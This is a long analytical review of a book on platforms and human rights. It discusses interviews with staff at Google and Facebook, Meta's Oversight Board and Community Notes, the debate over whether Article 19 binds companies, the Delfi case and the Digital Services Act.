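The staff Jørgensen met insisted that they took privacy seriously. At Google, for example, the technical lead on a new product had to document how it would collect, share, use and delete information. But they used "privacy" to mean users' control over what they shared with other users. One Facebook employee compared privacy settings to the dashboard in a car. None of them connected privacy with collecting less data, which is a basic principle in European law. Under their definition, the companies' business model creates no privacy problem as long as users have settings to adjust. Meta's later consent screens for European users follow much the same idea.

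Staff did see a problem when governments asked for the data. Allan said in 2014 that his relationship with Facebook was "fundamentally different from the power relationship between me and the government". He was right that they differ, since Facebook can't arrest anyone, and people can live without an account more easily than without a state. But the company's power isn't small. Jørgensen argues that large platforms have become a social infrastructure, which people find hard to leave because their contacts and years of their own material are there. The two kinds of power are also connected, because a government can only demand data that a company has collected.

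In a related article, Jørgensen compares this outlook to the United States' online freedom agenda, which celebrated the internet as a liberating force and treated human rights mainly as protection against repressive governments. She infers that the companies do not count their own practices as human rights issues, even though both had committed to the UN Guiding Principles, which cover everything a company does.

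### What the interviews can show

Policy staff are paid to present their company well, and Jørgensen says that the interviews added little to what the companies had already published. The interviews are therefore good evidence of the official view and of how consistently staff repeated it, but poor evidence of what engineers or content reviewers believed or what managers said in private. Without recordings, other scholars can't check the quotations or see how she worded her questions. The wording could matter, since a policy officer who hears "threats to human rights" may think of governments simply because lawyers commonly use the phrase that way.

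Jørgensen also states her conclusion more strongly in the book than in her earlier paper. In the book she describes the companies' "exclusive focus" on governments. *What Platforms Mean When They Talk About Human Rights* (Jørgensen, 2017) says that they focused primarily on governments and paid less attention to their own practices. The earlier wording is a better fit for evidence from 21 interviews.

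### Meta's practice since the book

Meta has since accepted in principle that its decisions raise human rights questions, and in March 2021 it adopted a human rights policy that commits it to the Guiding Principles. Its Oversight Board, which started work in late 2020, hears users' appeals and can overrule the company on individual posts. In April 2025, a majority of the Board allowed two Facebook posts showing South Africa's apartheid-era flag. The Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* explains that the posts broke a company rule but should stay up under international standards on freedom of expression. Under the 2016 EU code, breaking the company's rule would have been enough to remove them.

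Reuters' *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* notes that the Board operates independently but Meta funds it. *Actually Existing Platform Self-constraint … Up to a Point* raises the possibility that the Board shields Meta from pressure it should face and delays proper regulation. The Board has criticised Meta too often to be merely symbolic, but it rules on a tiny share of Meta's decisions, and the company can reject its wider recommendations.

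Meta made its largest recent change without consulting the Board. In January 2025 it ended professional fact-checking in the United States, loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity, and cut back automated detection of violations. Zuckerberg (2025), in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, complained that governments and established media had "pushed to censor more and more", much as Jørgensen's interviewees had blamed governments a decade earlier. But Meta also admitted that its own systems had wrongly removed posts, and her interviewees had not treated wrongful removals as a rights problem. EFF (2025), the digital rights group where York works, welcomed that admission and hoped Meta would apply the looser rules to everyone's speech, not just to contentious American politics.

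The Oversight Board objected that Meta had announced the changes hastily and published nothing about any human rights due diligence beforehand. It asked the company to assess the effects on LGBT people, immigrants and countries outside the West. OpenGlobalRights' *Zuckerberg's "updated" recipe for Meta* called the changes a retreat from Meta's earlier progress towards the Guiding Principles. Verfassungsblog's *The Meta Oversight Board in the Trump Era* (2025) argued that the Board itself was becoming too tolerant of discriminatory speech. In the same set of decisions, however, the Board ordered Meta to remove three posts supporting anti-immigrant riots in Britain. Jørgensen's finding fits the way Meta made this change rather well, although it no longer fits the company's stated policy.

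Meta replaced fact-checkers with Community Notes, in which users write notes that add context to misleading posts. Meta publishes a note only if people with differing views agree that it helps. When Meta consulted the Board about expanding the system abroad, it asked only which countries to leave out. Just Security pointed out that the Board's answer of March 2026 "neither endorses nor opposes" the expansion itself. The Board warned of serious human rights risks, particularly under repressive governments.

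In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. It kept the notes hidden from the public and continued to use fact-checkers during the trial, according to *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine* (Loupia, 2026). The Oversight Board urged Meta to keep professional fact-checking alongside the notes (The Straits Times, *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*, 2026). Meta reported 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 published notes, or about one note for every 28 contributors. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) objects that such numbers are little evidence of whether the notes work.

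Meta continues to make the kinds of mistakes York and Zuckerman described. In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) criticised it for removing the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, shortly before the midterm elections, and for restricting the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during his country's election. Meta blamed technical glitches, while critics alleged suppression (Combs, 2026). Facebook also blamed a "technical glitch" in 2016 for taking down a live video of the police shooting of Philando Castile, filmed by his girlfriend. The Oversight Board could not see why Meta had left No Kings out of a programme that guarantees human review for important civic accounts. It also complained that Meta publishes totals, such as the number of accounts removed, but no figures showing how well its enforcement works.

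## Does human rights law bind platform companies, and how have scholars received the book's answers?

No international human rights court will hear a user's complaint against Facebook, and none of the three legal chapters on this problem in Jørgensen's collection claims otherwise. Agnès Callamard thinks companies have human rights responsibilities that international law does not yet make enforceable. Tarlach McGonagle looks mainly to the duties of states, which a court can enforce. Molly Land goes furthest, arguing that many content removals by companies are legally acts of the state, and that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights already binds companies directly in a few respects.

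### What the drafters thought about private power

Callamard and Land both rely on the drafting history of Article 19, the Covenant's guarantee of free expression. The drafters knew that private actors could also censor. Delegates working on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) agreed that private groups, like governments, could deny people access to radio stations and other means of communication. They left this point out of the Declaration because they wanted a short statement of governments' moral obligations. When the Covenant was being drafted, some delegates proposed protecting expression only against "governmental action". Others objected that private financial interests and media monopolies could do as much harm, and the proposal failed. The final text also attaches "special duties and responsibilities" to freedom of expression.

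Land concludes that Article 19 applies, at least in part, to private actors. Callamard reads the same drafting history more cautiously, arguing that the drafters recognised private power but rejected the idea that companies have the same obligations as states. On her reading, speakers and media owners have special duties because they hold the right themselves, and the state must respond through regulation if they fail in those duties.

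Callamard's reading is more convincing. The failed proposal shows that the drafters wanted to protect people from private interference, but a state can provide that protection by passing laws. The UN Human Rights Committee also holds that the Covenant has no direct force between private parties. Land makes a good case for extending the law to companies, but a weaker case that it already binds them.

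### Callamard's two options

International lawyers have sometimes applied human rights law to bodies that are not states. Ben Emmerson, then the UN's special rapporteur on counterterrorism, argued in 2015 that Islamic State was legally bound to respect freedom of expression and assembly, and that human rights law applied more fully the more control it had over a territory. The legal scholar Andrew Clapham, whom Callamard follows, makes an actor's human rights obligations depend on its capacity, context and commitments. By that test, large platforms are strong candidates. They can remove or restore material across borders when most states can't, they run much of the online world, and they have promised to defend free expression. But an armed group that holds a town has displaced the government there, whereas a platform operates under governments that can still regulate it.

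Callamard's first option is "meaningful self-regulation". Her model comes from private security companies, which adopted an international code of conduct in 2010. An association in Geneva has overseen the code since 2013, with representatives of governments, companies and civil society on its board. The association certifies and monitors its members and handles complaints. Callamard wants platforms to accept something similar, with independent investigation and measures to correct violations. She calls the platforms' previous efforts "weak and hypocritical", partly because they refused to consider that their own terms of service might violate human rights.

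Governments hire security companies, however, and can refuse to hire any that have not joined the association. Callamard reports that some governments were considering this. Platforms earn their money from advertisers, who have no comparable reason to insist on users' rights, so the model would probably need legal backing.

Her second option is a new international framework, perhaps a treaty, that would give internet companies rights and duties of their own. It would have to settle what territory means online and give some legal weight to standards developed by industry. Callamard thinks the idea should be discussed but warns against negotiating it soon. With populist governments in power and respect for free expression declining, a treaty would probably reduce protection. Her caution is sensible, but it means delaying the second option when companies have avoided the first.

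### The European Court of Human Rights and Delfi

McGonagle examines the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights and the court that applies it. The court can address companies' conduct only through what a state has done or failed to do. Companies also have freedom of expression, so they can bring complaints of their own.

Estonian courts held the news site Delfi liable for unlawful comments that readers had posted under one of its articles, even though Delfi had software that filtered comments and a system for removing those that people reported. Delfi complained to the European Court of Human Rights, whose Grand Chamber ruled in 2015 that the Estonian decision did not violate the company's freedom of expression. The court considered most of the comments hate speech or incitement to violence, stressed that Delfi was a professional business that invited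 comments, and accepted that Delfi could have avoided liability by removing the comments "without delay".

McGonagle shares the dissenting judges' worry about those last two words. If a site's duty to act begins when a comment appears, and not when someone reports it, the only safe course is to check everything readers post. The court said its ruling did not cover social media platforms on which the provider offers no content of its own. The dissenters dismissed this as "damage control".

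The following year the court was more favourable to website operators in a Hungarian case, *MTE and Index.hu*, where it called the comments offensive and vulgar but not clearly unlawful. The distinction is reasonable in principle, but it relies heavily on the term "hate speech", which the court has never firmly defined. McGonagle doubts that ordinary moderators can make this distinction when the judges themselves make it inconsistently.

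He is more confident about the duties of states. A state cannot escape its positive obligations by handing them to a private body, and it must provide an effective remedy. But he adds that a state will ordinarily have no duty to step in when the interference is minor and the user can still speak effectively elsewhere. Someone who loses one post on a small forum would therefore be unlikely to win a case against the state.

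### When a removal is an act of the state

Land thinks that lawyers are too quick to treat a platform's removal of content as a private act. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out rules under which a state is responsible for the acts of its own organs, of bodies that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority, and of private parties acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. Land applies these rules to six ways in which governments use internet companies.

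| Form of pressure | Land's example | Is the result state action? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Chinese officials hire people to post distracting comments on social media | Yes |
| Command | A court orders a company to block an illegal file-sharing site | Yes |
| Delegation | Thailand makes companies strictly liable for prohibited content, so they must police their users | Yes |
| Notice and takedown | Germany's 2017 law threatened fines of up to €50 million if platforms failed to remove unlawful posts after a report | Yes, although Land at first says only that it could be |
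| Co-optation | A British counterterrorism unit reports posts to platforms for breaking the platforms' own rules | No, but the report itself is a state act |
| Informal pressure | The American government pressed PayPal and Amazon to stop doing business with WikiLeaks | Not usually |

The state must therefore justify the first four under the Covenant's three-part test of legality, legitimate purpose and necessity. Otherwise a government could avoid the limits on its own power by getting a company to censor for it.

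The contentious categories are delegation and notice-and-takedown. Land points out that a newspaper that risks a fine for defamation is responsible for its own words, while a platform has to judge someone else's. The platform has an interest in free expression generally, because users' posts are part of its product, but hardly any interest in a particular post. If keeping the post could lead to a fine, deleting it is financially safer.

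Land is right about the incentive, but a company that responds to it is not necessarily exercising governmental authority. Many laws make businesses police their customers, and a bar that refuses to serve a drunk customer to protect its licence does not become part of the state. Land accepts that most secondary liability is different, and she bases the distinction on the unusually strong incentive to remove too much. A court can provide much the same protection more simply by asking whether the law that threatens the fine restricts expression too much, since that law is certainly an act of the state. The European Court of Human Rights examined Estonia's liability ruling in this way without treating Delfi as part of the Estonian government.

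Land's scheme is especially useful for arrangements that look voluntary. She places the EU's 2016 hate speech code close to delegation because the companies agreed to it under threat of legislation. Jørgensen's interviewees at Google and Facebook were comfortable with such cooperation, but on Land's account it deserves as much suspicion as a formal order.

### Duties that fall on the company

Land derives limited duties from Article 19 for decisions that are really private. Every intermediary (a company that stands between people who publish online and their readers) should explain its policies and practices, offer a way to complain, and remedy harm to expression when it is linked to that harm. A "gatekeeper" must also check its content rules against the three-part test that states have to pass.

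Land identifies gatekeepers by their dominance, the kind of service they provide, how much political speech it carries and whether users have adequate alternatives. A blogger can move to another host fairly easily, but someone who leaves Facebook can't take her friends along. Even a gatekeeper may consider its business needs and its users' preferences, because the Covenant allows restrictions that protect the rights of others, and Land counts commercial rights among these.

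Land writes that a company's duties begin only when it interferes with someone's expression, and she expects mainly dominant companies to do this, yet she gives every intermediary duties to provide explanations and remedies. She also suggests that when an intermediary of any size suspends an account, it could be bound on the same terms as a state. That is far too broad, because it would cover a volunteer who bans a rude member from a gardening forum. Her gatekeeper test would handle this case better, since the banned member has plenty of other places to post.

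The state has to do the rest. It should require platforms to explain their decisions and handle complaints, use competition law to preserve alternatives, and perhaps let users take their data elsewhere. In some cases it might regulate a platform as a public utility or forbid a dominant one to discriminate between posts based on their content. An American government would have trouble imposing such a ban. Callamard cites a 2016 ruling that the Constitution protects Google's decisions about what to remove, as it protects a newspaper editor's.

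Suppose Facebook deletes a German woman's post accusing her local police of brutality. If a court ordered the deletion, Land treats it as Germany's act, which Germany must justify. Land also treats the deletion as Germany's act if someone reported the post as illegal and Facebook deleted it to avoid a fine. If the police reported the post for breaking Facebook's rules, Germany must justify the report, but the deletion remains Facebook's act.

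If Facebook acted alone, Land would next ask whether it is a gatekeeper. It very probably is, so it must show that its rule was clear, that the deletion served a legitimate aim, and that a milder measure such as a warning label would not have been enough. It also owes the woman an explanation and a way to complain. If it gives her neither, she still can't take Facebook to an international court. She has to rely on German or EU law, and if that law offers no remedy, her human rights complaint is against Germany. In practice she may not know which of these things happened, because she sees only that the post has gone.

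### The Digital Services Act

Under the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, a platform that removes or demotes a post must tell the user why. It must say whether it relied on the law or on its own terms, whether it acted on someone's report, and whether it used automated tools. York and Zuckerman had feared that users would never discover demotions.

She then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform may not decide the complaint using software alone. If she is dissatisfied with the outcome, she can go to a certified outside body, although its decision does not bind the platform. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess each year the risks they pose, including risks to fundamental rights, and take steps to reduce them.

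All this closely resembles what Land asked for, but that does not show that she influenced the Act. David Kaye and the campaigners at Ranking Digital Rights had been pressing companies for greater transparency before her chapter appeared. The Act also differs from her scheme because it identifies the largest services by their number of users, regardless of whether those users have alternatives. And it keeps a version of notice and takedown, under which a host that knows about illegal content must act quickly or risk liability. Hosts therefore still have an incentive to delete too much, even if users now have better ways to object.

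More important for the book's legal dispute, the Act binds companies because it is EU law. Enforcing a deadline for complaints doesn't require deciding whether Article 19 binds Facebook directly. This favours the older view, which McGonagle sets out in detail, that human rights apply to companies mainly through the state.

Enforcement has been slower than the Act's text might suggest. In October 2025 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge removals effectively, because their appeals processes gave users no way to explain themselves or supply evidence. The Commission imposed its first fine under the Act that December, but for other failings. It fined X €120 million over misleading blue ticks, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers.

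### How reviewers received the book

Reviews of the whole book are hard to find. The most substantial is Minna Aslama Horowitz's *Oikeuksien ongelmat alustojen aikakaudella* ("The problems of rights in the age of platforms"), published in Finnish in the journal *Media & viestintä*. She recommends the collection as an excellent textbook and a good basis for debate. She finds Callamard's legal approach refreshing and even hopeful after so many chapters about the power of platforms and algorithms.

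One of Horowitz's three main complaints is that several chapters describe a problem without working out what human rights mean in that setting. No treaty contains Zuboff's "right to the future tense", for example, and a reader can accept her whole account of manipulation and still not know what a court should do about it. The complaint applies much less to the chapters on law, where Land says which duties arise and who owes them.

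Horowitz's second complaint is that the book reduces human rights to the rights of people in the Global North, who take part in the data economy easily and actively. About 40 percent of the world's population was still offline when she wrote. She also points to Myanmar and Sri Lanka, where limited internet access and Facebook's dominance helped hate speech and propaganda spread, and where ethnic minorities suffered violence. Jørgensen admits in her introduction that most of the examples are European and American, but this does not make up for the omission. In countries like Myanmar and Sri Lanka, the worst failure may be not removing a post, and the state that ought to regulate the platform may share the blame for the violence.

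Third, Horowitz finds that the book concentrates on problems, which come to seem almost insurmountable, and in this she compares it to the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*. She accepts that this was partly deliberate. Jørgensen had told APC that the aim "was to point to the challenges", but she also said in that interview that the book used human rights to propose possible solutions, so it is fair to judge them. Land's solutions are detailed enough for a legislator to use, while Callamard's still need someone to make the companies or the governments act.

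### Should platforms moderate by human rights law?

Scholars have argued more about whether platform companies should follow human rights law than about this book. Kaye made the best-known case for it in a 2018 report to the UN, which Land quotes. He urged companies to recognise human rights law as "the authoritative global standard" for expression on their platforms, in place of varying national laws or their own interests. A company with users in nearly every country needs some standard, and one that most governments have formally accepted is easier to defend than its managers' preferences. Human rights law also gives the company a principled reason to refuse when a government wants a critic silenced.

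Land herself raises a good objection. States are not supposed to choose which opinions people hear, so human rights law has had little need for rules on how to choose, but platforms make such choices constantly. She imagines Facebook being paid to pick the speakers at a public rally, and asks what criteria it should use. The Covenant can help decide whether a post may be removed, but it gives little guidance on which lawful posts should appear first. Even the European court finds hate speech hard to define, as McGonagle shows, so the law is often vague about removals too.

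Other critics think the human rights standard is misdirected. Belic, Canfield and colleagues introduce a symposium on the question in *The Promise and Perils of Human Rights for Governing Digital Platforms* (2024). The symposium was not a response to Jørgensen's book, although van Hoboken contributed to both. They report the criticism that human rights, with their focus on individuals and states and their non-confrontational language, have been as likely to stabilise corporate power as to challenge it. In one contribution, Yohannes Ayalew objects that the usual approach privileges individualism and neglects most African languages. He would add collective rights, including linguistic rights, and communal duties. Kebene Wodajo and Catherine McDonald doubt that state-centred law can work where the state lacks the means or the will to protect people. Horowitz makes a similar complaint about the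 book.

Dominique Carlon argues that companies use human rights to present themselves as cautious and proportionate, removing only the worst material, while their spam rules give them wide power to remove and arrange posts for commercial reasons. A company could publish a good human rights policy without limiting that power.

Belic and colleagues present Stefania Di Stefano's reply that such criticism assumes an outdated view of international law, with strict boundaries between states and companies and between binding and non-binding rules. She thinks people can use the vocabulary of human rights to challenge private power, and that the supposed weaknesses may be the beginnings of legal change. Ramiro Alvarez Ugarte gives the example of human rights impact assessments, which had a fragile legal basis under the UN Guiding Principles. The Digital Services Act now gives them a role in binding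 law, which may make them more effective.

The critics are right that human rights law can't determine how a platform should rank lawful posts, and that it is compatible with a good deal of corporate power. Their case against applying it to removals is weaker. A user who has lost a post or an account is an individual with a grievance, and reasons, an appeal and an outside review are useful to her whatever one thinks of individualism. Ayalew's point about languages also applies here, since an appeal does little good if no one at the company can read the post.
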